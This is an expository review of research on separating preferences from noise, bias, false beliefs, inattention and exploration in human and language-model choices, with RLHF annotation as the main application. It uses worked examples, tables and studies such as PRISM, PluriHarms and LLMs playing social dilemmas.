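Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for disagreement that developers should keep. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local life. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each had majority approval. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963,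 when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that they held considered views.

### Answers from people without an opinion

An annotator has to respond even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four classes:

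- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, from whatever the wording or context brings to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or in how the person carried it out, such as not reading the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may be weak or unsettled.

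Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from ratings on a 100-point scale, not from choices between two answers. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a language model. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted those 44 into their classes.

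| Class | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

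The 57% is a share of 44 inconsistent cases, so it does not mean that most annotators lack opinions. The classes also depend partly on what the exchange was about, because an inconsistent rating counts as a non-attitude if the content gives people no plausible reason to prefer anything. Inconsistent ratings of greetings were therefore bound to be classed as non-attitudes. Someone who was not paying attention could also have rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but a person can pass a check and still rate a greeting without thinking.

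The evidence for constructed preferences comes mainly from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

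A β of zero fairly describes a non-attitude, because the response carries no information about what the person values, but a constructed preference does carry some. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. When the wording decides the answer, however, the reward model may learn to reward the wording.

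Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and is therefore not ordinary noise. But random answers average 50, so they would also make very harmful prompts look milder, and a person who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The consistent half's higher ratings may therefore not be more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

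### Beliefs about what the model can do

An annotator who knows exactly what they want may still mislead the developer if they misjudge what the model can do. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine. One answer correctly states the dose, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The annotator considers how the model will answer the next user, and values a correct dose at 1, a wrong dose at −9 and a referral at 0.

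If the annotator believes the model gets 95% of doses right, stating a dose is worth 0.5 on average, and with a β of 1 they will prefer that answer 62% of the time. If they believe it gets 80% right, stating a dose is worth −1 on average, and they will prefer it only 27% of the time. Their values are the same in both cases, but a developer who ignores beliefs will infer from the second set of labels that the annotator likes referrals better, and no positive β would reverse that conclusion.

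Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, include the annotator's expectations about the system in the softmax. The annotator judges each action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as the annotator expects. In their main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, and a car that drives badly may go over the edge if it learns from this label.

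An experiment with simulated driving tested whether beliefs affect labels. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group.

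People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we repeatedly picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious of the two about 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

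The crash video may have made people more nervous about driving in general, without changing what they believed about this car. To address this, Dandekar and colleagues asked people which skills the car still needed to learn. A language model scored the replies, and those from people who had seen the crash showed less confidence in the car. The researchers also analyzed only the responses in which people said they were extremely confident. The experiment did not involve answers from language models, so the effect on preference labels for such answers could be larger or smaller.

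In simulations, annotators' wrong beliefs about a robot could lower or raise its score. The robot crossed a grid with a goal and two cliffs, and learned from simulated annotators. A robot that never slipped scored 7.92 on average when annotators knew this, but only 3.49 when they thought it made 10% of its moves at random. A robot that really did make 10% of its moves at random scored 3.11 when annotators thought it never slipped, but only 1.47 when they knew the truth.

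As a remedy, Dandekar and colleagues propose that developers show annotators typical behaviour from the current model before asking for labels. This would not change β. The examples have to be representative, since a developer could also use flattering ones to steer the labels.

### Lowering β for biased choices

People make some mistakes in a predictable direction. In one psychology problem, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on labels that contain this mistake will learn it.

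*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for every comparison. Another language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives a β of 0.05.

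That experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. In the simulated labels, the biased answer was preferred up to five times as often as the correct one. The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42% of the time.

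| Labels for the correct and the biased answer | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with a β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 1 to 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 1 to 5 | 2% | 54% |

With three biased labels to each correct one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did as badly as fixing it at 1. Changing a shared β alters only the size of the fitted reward gap, which still favours the biased answer. Training the language model on that reward then turned a three-to-one majority in the labels into near-unanimity in the model's answers. The same process could nearly eliminate a minority view that reflects real disagreement.

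Lowering β only reduces a label's influence. Suppose the one correct label gets a β of 0.95 and each of the three biased labels gets 0.05. The best-fitting gap is then about 2.5 in favour of the correct answer, because the correct label outweighs the other three. But if all four annotators had picked the biased answer, the reward model would still prefer that answer. A label can count in favour of the rejected answer only if its β is negative, and this method never assigns a negative β.

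The correction therefore depends on the judge recognising the biased answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also set β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the annotator had chosen. The trained model was correct 9% of the time, no better than with a fixed β, compared with 55% when β depended on the chosen answer. In the larger experiment, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every kind of bias that the judge detected at least 85% of the time. It rose by at most 1 point for the four kinds on which the judge did little better than chance. The researchers had also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the judge had the answers reversed.

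This works for questions like Linda's because they have a correct answer. But many labels concern tone, politics or how much risk to accept, where a judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias and discount it. The paper acknowledges the danger of paternalism, but defends the method by arguing that it targets errors psychologists have documented for decades.

### A separate β for each annotator

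Developers can also give each annotator their own β, so that careful people count for more. Annotators seem to differ enough for this to matter. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that the most sensitive person had a β six times that of the least sensitive.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rewards and every worker's β together by alternating between the two. They compute the rewards from the current values of β, then update each β according to how well that worker's choices agree with those rewards. In the 60% example, the random clickers would end up with a β near zero. If the careful readers have a β of 1, the gap returns to 0.85.

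The benefit on real data was small. In a dataset of 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model with one β for everyone. It helped much more when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. On a smaller dataset about how hard passages are to read, the method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%. An older method, which in effect gives each worker a lapse rate instead of a β, reached 70.0%.

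The method needs many labels from each worker, and its accuracy fell in simulations when the same number of labels came from more people. Like other softmax methods, it also has to fix the scale of the rewards by convention. Liu and colleagues point out that using one β per person means assuming that the person is equally reliable on every topic, but a programmer may judge code very well and medical advice poorly. Some researchers therefore also let β vary with the topic.

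More seriously, the method assumes everyone shares the same rewards. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer thorough ones. The best fit gives the majority a positive β and the minority a negative one, which Shejole and colleagues interpret as indicating an adversarial worker. Every minority vote for a thorough answer then counts as evidence that brief answers are better. This is harmless when annotators judge who looks older, since someone who is consistently wrong about that is still informative. But to learn what people want, developers need to fit different rewards to different people.

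### Whether large datasets average errors out

A common defence of the standard method is that mistakes cancel out over enough labels. Whether they do depends on why people make them.

| Reason for the labels | What more labels show |
|---|---|
| No preference | Correctly, a gap near zero |
| Random clicks | Which answer is better, but with too small a gap |
| Differences that are easier to notice in some pairs than in others | Possibly the wrong ranking |
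| A false belief or bias that most annotators share | The wrong answer, with growing confidence |
| Lasting disagreement | What the majority prefers |

Annotators' limited computation can cause errors that largely cancel, as when each loses track of a long proof at a different step. But if they all save effort by trusting the longer answer, their errors will add up, as the driver's repeated trips on the slow road did. Annotators rarely explore deliberately, because they see both answers before they choose and learn nothing extra by picking the worse one.

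The defence works best for random clicks, but even then it works only if the share of random clicks is about the same for every comparison, which is unlikely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels ranges from very low to almost 50% across public datasets, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

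Xing shows how uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see why B is better than C, but few check the fact that makes A better than both. With 100 labels for each pair, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But when all pairs have the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, and B has 128 to A's 120. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and would still do so with a million labels in the same proportions.

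Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each of the 32 models explained the votes, the log odds would add up to zero around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. The sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The differences were small, however, and the votes came from many people with many different prompts, so real disagreement could also have caused them.

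More labels of the same kind cannot show whether an even split means that the two answers are about equally good or that people missed a difference between them. Response times might help, since people in the experiment with the bars took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But an annotator who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer may choose that answer quickly and confidently, and the short response time would then suggest a large gap in favour of the wrong answer.

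In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues suggest asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, because ordinary labels record a near-tie and an obvious win the same way. In their main tests, they derived these comparisons from scores language models had given the answers. One version of their method predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the next-best method, although it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost accuracy on strong ones. The extra question could reveal that an annotator barely cared which answer won, but it would help less when an annotator missed an error, since they cannot say how much an error matters if they did not notice it.

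## Estimating several sources together: language models in social dilemmas

A researcher can instruct a language model to care only about the environment, for example, and then check whether a method for inferring preferences recovers that goal from the model's choices. Researchers can't tell human annotators what to value in this way. They can also ask the model the same question in ten separate conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers, whereas a person might remember the question and hedge. Variation between the model's answers helps to separate random choices from consistent mistakes.

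*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested a method that replaces the temperature with five parameters and estimates them together with the chooser's preferences. A preference here is a weight that helps predict choices and implies nothing about feelings. The choosers were the language models Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8.

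Parameter values fitted to language models need not hold for people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models at rock-paper-scissors, using an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program for people predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and vice versa. However, a tendency to repeat the last move appeared in the programs for people and for most of the language models.

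*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep most of a growing pot or pass the decision to the other player. By default, eight language models played more predictably than people. Instructions based on real participants' concern for others made the models' play more humanlike. Even so, in one version of the game, flipping a coin at every turn came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.

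### Five parameters in place of one

In each of Abels and colleagues' games, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Both players receive 10 tokens a round and choose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that raises the players' total earnings but costs the contributor.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
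- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is how hard to exploit a shared stock, which collapses if it runs too low.

The choices also help or harm the environment, which the games score separately from tokens. The method values an outcome as

value = [m × ((1 − s) × own tokens + s × partner's tokens) − q × difference in tokens + e × environment] / 10,

where m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and s is the partner's share of the weight on money. A negative q describes a player who likes inequality.

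The method turns these values into choice probabilities as follows:

1. It calculates two values for each action. Q_full counts all remaining rounds but multiplies each later round by a further discount factor, δ. Q_one counts only the current round.
2. It applies a softmax to each set of values, with an extra term for repetition: p(a) is proportional to exp(β × Q(a) + b × r(a)), where r(a) is 1 if a was the player's previous action and 0 otherwise. A b of 1 multiplies the odds of repeating an action by 2.7, and a negative b favours switching.
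3. It mixes the two resulting probabilities, p_full and p_one. The planning weight ω is the share of decisions that ignore the future entirely, whereas δ makes the future count for less in every other decision.
4. It adds lapses at a rate of ε, spread evenly over the 11 actions.

The full rule is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/11.

The weights must satisfy m + |q| + e = 1, because choices alone cannot separate their overall scale from β. This constraint assumes that the overall strength of preferences is the same for every player. One instruction in the study told the language model to care about none of these outcomes. No weights that satisfy the constraint can describe such a player, so the method would have to treat its indifference as carelessness, with a β near zero or a lapse rate near 1. Abels and colleagues left this instruction out when they compared inferred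 preferences with intended ones.

β is still a catch-all, though a smaller one. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only how closely choices follow the calculated values. A player who misjudges the values and a player who judges them correctly but picks erratically can have the same β. The rule also has no term for false beliefs or deliberate exploration. The prompts disclosed the rules and the partner's strategy, so the players had little to learn, but a language model that misread its prompt would still distort the other estimates.

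### Selfish, short-sighted or impatient

A low contribution may mean that a player gives little weight to others, plans only one round ahead or discounts the future. Suppose contributing costs a player 4 tokens, gives the partner 3 at once and returns 3 to the player in the next round. A far-sighted player who values the partner's tokens half as much as their own would gain −4 + 1.5 + 3 = 0.5 by contributing, and so contributes. The table shows three players who do not contribute, and how they would respond to larger benefits.

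| Player | Value of contributing | Contributes if the partner gets 9 | Contributes if the player gets back 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, but far-sighted | −1 | No | Yes |
| Generous, but ignores the next round | −2.5 | Yes | No |
| Generous, but values the next round at half | −1 | Yes | Yes |

In the original game, the selfish player and the impatient one both value contributing at −1, so a softmax can give them identical probabilities. Changing the benefits would distinguish the two players, but repeating the same game would not. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 scenarios per game, with different returns, partners and numbers of rounds. Final rounds are especially useful because there is no future left to ignore or discount. The researchers also ran 100 of the scenarios ten times each to measure how much the answers varied.

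Their method gives a probability to every combination of preferences and behavioural parameters, so if selfishness and impatience fit the choices equally well, the estimate of selfishness has a wide range. When choices are ambiguous, the starting assumptions matter. The method initially treats every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but gives more weight to full planning, mild discounting and few lapses, so it will tend to attribute an ambiguous low contribution to selfishness. Abels and colleagues concede that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making".

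### Recovering the stated goals

The researchers wrote 24 persona profiles, each describing what a player should care about, and gave every profile to all three language models. Twenty-three had definite target weights. The correlation between intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma.

These correlations are high partly because the profiles range from one extreme to the other. The inferred s averaged 0.05 for players told to value only their own tokens and 0.93 for those told to value only their partner's. The method barely distinguished intermediate goals, inferring average money weights of 0.47 and 0.48 when the intended weights were 1/3 and 1/2. Players told to care only about the environment should have had an e of 1. Their inferred e averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42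 in the common-pool dilemma. The language models may have followed the instruction less faithfully there, the game may be poor at revealing that goal, or the choice rule may be wrong for it.

Abels and colleagues compared the full method with four restricted versions to find out what improved predictions, using scenarios not used in the fitting. They did not remove the mechanisms one at a time. The last row of the table is a version they did not report.

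| Preferences | β | Planning, discounting, repetition and lapses | Predictions compared with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As instructed | Nearly infinite | Perfect planning, no other flaws | Worse |
| As instructed | Fitted | Fitted | Worse, by a smaller margin |
| As instructed | Fitted | Perfect planning, no other flaws | Worse |
| Fitted | Nearly infinite | Perfect planning, no other flaws | Worse on most measures |
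| Fitted | Fitted | Perfect planning, no other flaws | Not reported |

The comparisons leave out the standard version, which has fitted preferences and a single temperature. They show that fitting both preferences and flaws helps, but they do not show whether five flaw parameters predict better than temperature alone, or which of the other four matters most.

Tests across games give better evidence for the inferred preferences. Parameters taken from one game and used unchanged in another usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming that the player pursued its stated goals perfectly. The weights therefore seem to capture more than the quirks of one game.

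The preferences estimated from the games did not match those the same language models expressed outside them. Without a persona, all three models valued another person's tokens about as much as their own in standard tests, such as choosing how to divide money. In the games, they put almost all the weight on their own tokens. Short planning cannot fully explain the difference, because the difference also appeared in final rounds. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a similar gap: offering language models outcomes they had ranked highly did not improve their work. A language model may have no single set of preferences for an analyst to recover.

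False beliefs could cause further errors in other settings. A player who wrongly expects its partner to stop cooperating may contribute little and look selfish. Abels and colleagues warn that when the partner's strategy is unknown, such mistakes could be misread as preferences.

### Correct beliefs and bad moves

A language model can also have the right information and fail to use it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked an older model, Gemma 2, to play slot machines using a standard formula that includes an information bonus. The model worked out the right machine 87% of the time. In those cases, it played that machine only 21% of the time and the best machine it had already tried 58% of the time. A temperature would treat this preference for familiar machines as noise.

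Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked whether bad moves come from wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on either. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. The analysis covered 3,194 moves and went as follows:

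1. The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that read information from a language model's internal activity, to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key and the door was open.
2. They fitted a softmax with β = 1 to its moves, to infer how much it valued each situation.
3. They calculated how much value each move lost, and divided the loss into two parts. The belief–action gap is the loss compared with the best single move given the estimated belief. The remainder is what the model could have gained by knowing its situation for certain.

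In the worked example, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up 3.95, while a player who knew its situation could expect 5.34. Moving right therefore has a belief–action gap of 1.48, and knowing the situation would add another 1.39.

| Average over all moves | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of certainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
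| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the moves matched the estimated beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become less precise. In situations not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve the moves simply by giving the model a clearer picture of the grid.

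But a less certain belief can shrink the gap even if the model makes the same move. Suppose the model moves left when right is worth 1 more. If the estimated belief is certain of this position, the gap is 1. If the belief is evenly split between this position and another where left is worth 1 more, the two moves are equally good on average and the gap is 0.

The gap also includes any error in the inferred values. These values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Changing β did not alter the overall pattern, but doing so cannot correct values that are in the wrong order. Like a temperature, the gap partly measures what the analyst's model failed to explain. Okcu and colleagues say their measures alone do not identify the cause of a failure.

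They also interrupted the language model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured, and asked it six questions about the adjacent walls, the key and the door. The favoured move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. False beliefs about these facts cannot explain those 66 switches, though they could have contributed to the other 95.

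The reasoning text strongly influenced the model's move. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, it always switched to that move if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or higher. Adding a neutral sentence changed the favoured move in about 10% of cases.

A model could answer all six questions correctly without having worked out which route leads to the key. Its bad move would then come from limited computation, as with the four-in-a-row players, rather than from a failure to act on its conclusions. That explanation is less plausible for the model's three moves into a wall, because seeing that a blocked direction leads nowhere takes no planning. When asked separately, the model correctly reported the wall each time, though it may not have used that information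 when it chose the move.

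## What separates the sources, and which choices reveal values

The five sources of worse choices can produce identical behaviour, but their effects should differ when the situation changes. The table gives predictions for six changes. Raising the stakes means multiplying every payoff by the same number, and shortening the horizon means leaving fewer choices to come. The small bonus goes to the option the person has been passing over. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that researchers tested in one of the earlier cases, with roughly the expected result. A double dagger (‡) marks a prediction whose test gave a surprising result.

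| Source | Higher stakes | More time | Correct information | Same choice again | Shorter horizon | Small bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No change † | No change | No change | Answer may change ‡ | No change | Takes the bonus ‡ |
| Limited computation | Fewer worse choices, if people think longer | Fewer worse choices ‡ | No change | Same mistake † | Fewer worse choices † | No change, if it lies beyond the planning limit |
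| False belief | No change | No change | Worse choices stop † | Same mistake | No change | No change, if the belief rules the option out |
| Inattention | Fewer worse choices ‡ | No change, unless time was short | Worse choices stop, if the person notices it ‡ | Usual option again † | More worse choices | No change, if unseen |
| Exploration | No change, since information is worth more too | No change | Worse choices stop ‡ | Same answer ‡ | Worse choices stop † | Takes it only if it outweighs what they would learn † |

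A softmax with fixed values and a fixed β fits only the indifference row, where the value gap is zero. For any other gap, it predicts that worse choices become rarer as the stakes rise, and that time, information and the horizon have no effect.

Researchers tested 14 of the 30 predictions, and half of those results were surprising. People who changed their answers were often not indifferent, since some paid for a coin flip and others refused a bonus that should have decided their choice if they were indifferent. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, changed the other on each line of a list, and let people mix the two on every line. Someone indifferent on one line should clearly prefer one option on the next, but most people mixed on most lines.

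With extra seconds, four-in-a-row players searched deeper but did not play better, though *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that time pressure substantially hurts even elite chess players. Much larger rewards barely improved people's attention to the coloured balls, and Medicare members hardly noticed a cost printed in an appendix. Showing people both payoffs removed their reason to explore, but they still chose the worse option many times. When gambling games were repeated, most of the noise in people's choices did not recur. False belief is the least tested source, and in the closest test, the driving videos changed people's judgements only slightly.

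In principle, two changes are enough to identify any one of the five sources. Suppose a visitor keeps eating at a restaurant that an analyst thinks is the worse of two. The analyst first shortens her stay from six evenings to one and then gives her accurate reviews, in that order because the information cannot be taken back. If she was exploring, the shorter stay makes her stop. If she was inattentive, it gives her even less reason to read the other menu. If she is indifferent or misinformed, she carries on as before, and the reviews change her choice only if she was misinformed. If she found it hard to plan six dinners, she may choose better with only one to plan, as an explorer would, but reviews alone would not have helped her with the longer stay. The method assumes that she has only one reason for her choice, which is rarely a safe assumption.

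### What each choice reveals

A choice reveals how the options compared as the person saw them at the time. If someone switches freely between two options, and a small bonus on either is enough to make them choose it, the options are worth nearly the same to them, and a program acting for them can pick the cheaper one.

When a person's computation is limited, we can infer from their choice only how they rank the outcomes they considered. The two-step planner who took the prize of 1 showed only that they preferred it to nothing.

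When a person acts on a false belief, the analyst has to infer her values using her probabilities instead of the true ones. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella all day under a clear sky because she thought the chance of rain was 80%. If carrying it has a disutility of 1 for her, getting wet must have a disutility of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25.

A shopper who never looks at the bottom shelf reveals almost nothing about how much they would like the coffee there. At most, their choice shows that they did not expect looking to be worth the effort.

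Exploratory choices reveal how much a person values information. A gambler who picks a machine that looks 8 points worse, with five more plays to come, expects to gain at least 8 points from what they learn. Their last play is better evidence of which machine they think pays more, because they have no later plays in which to use what they learn.

### Borderline cases

The shopper who decides not to look is hard to classify, because saving effort is one of the things they value. If a program can compare prices by itself and finds the same coffee for £2 less, it should order that one, but if the shopper would have to read 40 labels first, it should leave them alone.

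Thinking also takes time. Russek and colleagues point out that chess players train themselves to recognise the positions that deserve long thought. A quick, slightly inferior move in a quiet position may be a sensible way to save time for later, but the same haste in a critical position is probably a mistake.

Lapses can also be hard to tell from exploration. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports that two monkeys making choices for rewards tended to learn more in sessions with more lapses (a correlation of 0.49 across 89 sessions). Disengagement is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lapses, since monkeys that had stopped paying attention should have learned less. But the result does not prove that the monkeys were exploring, because learning was measured by how strongly a reward affected the next choice. An animal that overreacts to every reward would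 score highly on this measure and also make more choices that look like lapses.

Some apparent noise comes from none of the five sources. For example, a commuter might take the slow train on Fridays to sit with a friend.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Every inference so far has relied on some assumption about what people want or how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is necessary. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limits. The analyst sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even an analyst who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not work out R, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the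 planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations do very well by this standard:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
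- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Armstrong remarked in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat people as fully rational, which would mean that every decision anyone ever took was the best possible. Such explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the reward with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses the sign again before acting. The two reversals make the program only slightly longer. The softmax has the same symmetry, because β × V equals (−β) × (−V). Someone who eats at canteen A on 70% of days may prefer it by 0.85 with a β of 1, or prefer canteen B by 0.85 with a β of −1. Analysts rule out the second reading by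 requiring β to be positive, a reasonable assumption that they did not infer from the person's choices.

Different combinations of beliefs and wants can explain the same choice, as in a poker hand where Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the analyst assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

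The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with the number of human biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple account. But human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might do so using a person's real wants and limits. Even then, the version with both signs reversed would be almost as short.

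To infer what people want, Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Researchers in the earlier cases also made such assumptions, for example that students prefer more money to less and that chess players want to win. Some fitted a person's beliefs or β on tasks with a known goal and assumed that these would carry over to a task with an unknown goal. The table of predictions can help to identify values only if people get closer to what they want when they have more time and better information. An analyst who thought that people show their true desires only in haste would draw the opposite conclusions from the table.

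More data can reduce the number of assumptions but not eliminate them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work in which observing someone in several environments narrows down their possible rewards. That work takes as given a model of how the person chooses, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's analyst has to learn the model and the rewards together.

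### What response times add

How long a person takes to choose also provides evidence that can replace some assumptions about noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) begins with a case in which the usual assumptions mislead. A person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies from day to day, so that an amount m has utility m^α, with α uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.4. They take the certain 1 whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time, so fitting a softmax with β = 1 gives the certain 1 a utility 0.41 higher than the gamble's. But the gamble's average utility is actually 0.05 higher, because its advantage on the days they prefer it is larger, on average, than its disadvantage on the other days.

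The example depends on treating an amount of 1 as equally valuable every day. If instead an amount of 20 is equally valuable every day, the certain 1 has the higher average utility. The choices are the same on either scale, so they cannot show which scale is right.

Response times might, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the response always gets faster as the gap in utility at that moment grows. Suppose a person takes A with probability p, which is at least a half. Let F_A(t) be the share of their A choices made within t seconds, and F_B(t) the share of their B choices. Then A is at least as good as B on average if, for every t,

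F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t).

In other words, whatever the time limit, the number of B choices made so far must never exceed the number of A choices. The table shows two invented people who each choose A 60 times and B 40 times.

| Time limit | Choices of A (both people) | Choices of B (first person) | Choices of B (second person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 35 | 18 | 34 |
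| 3 seconds | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

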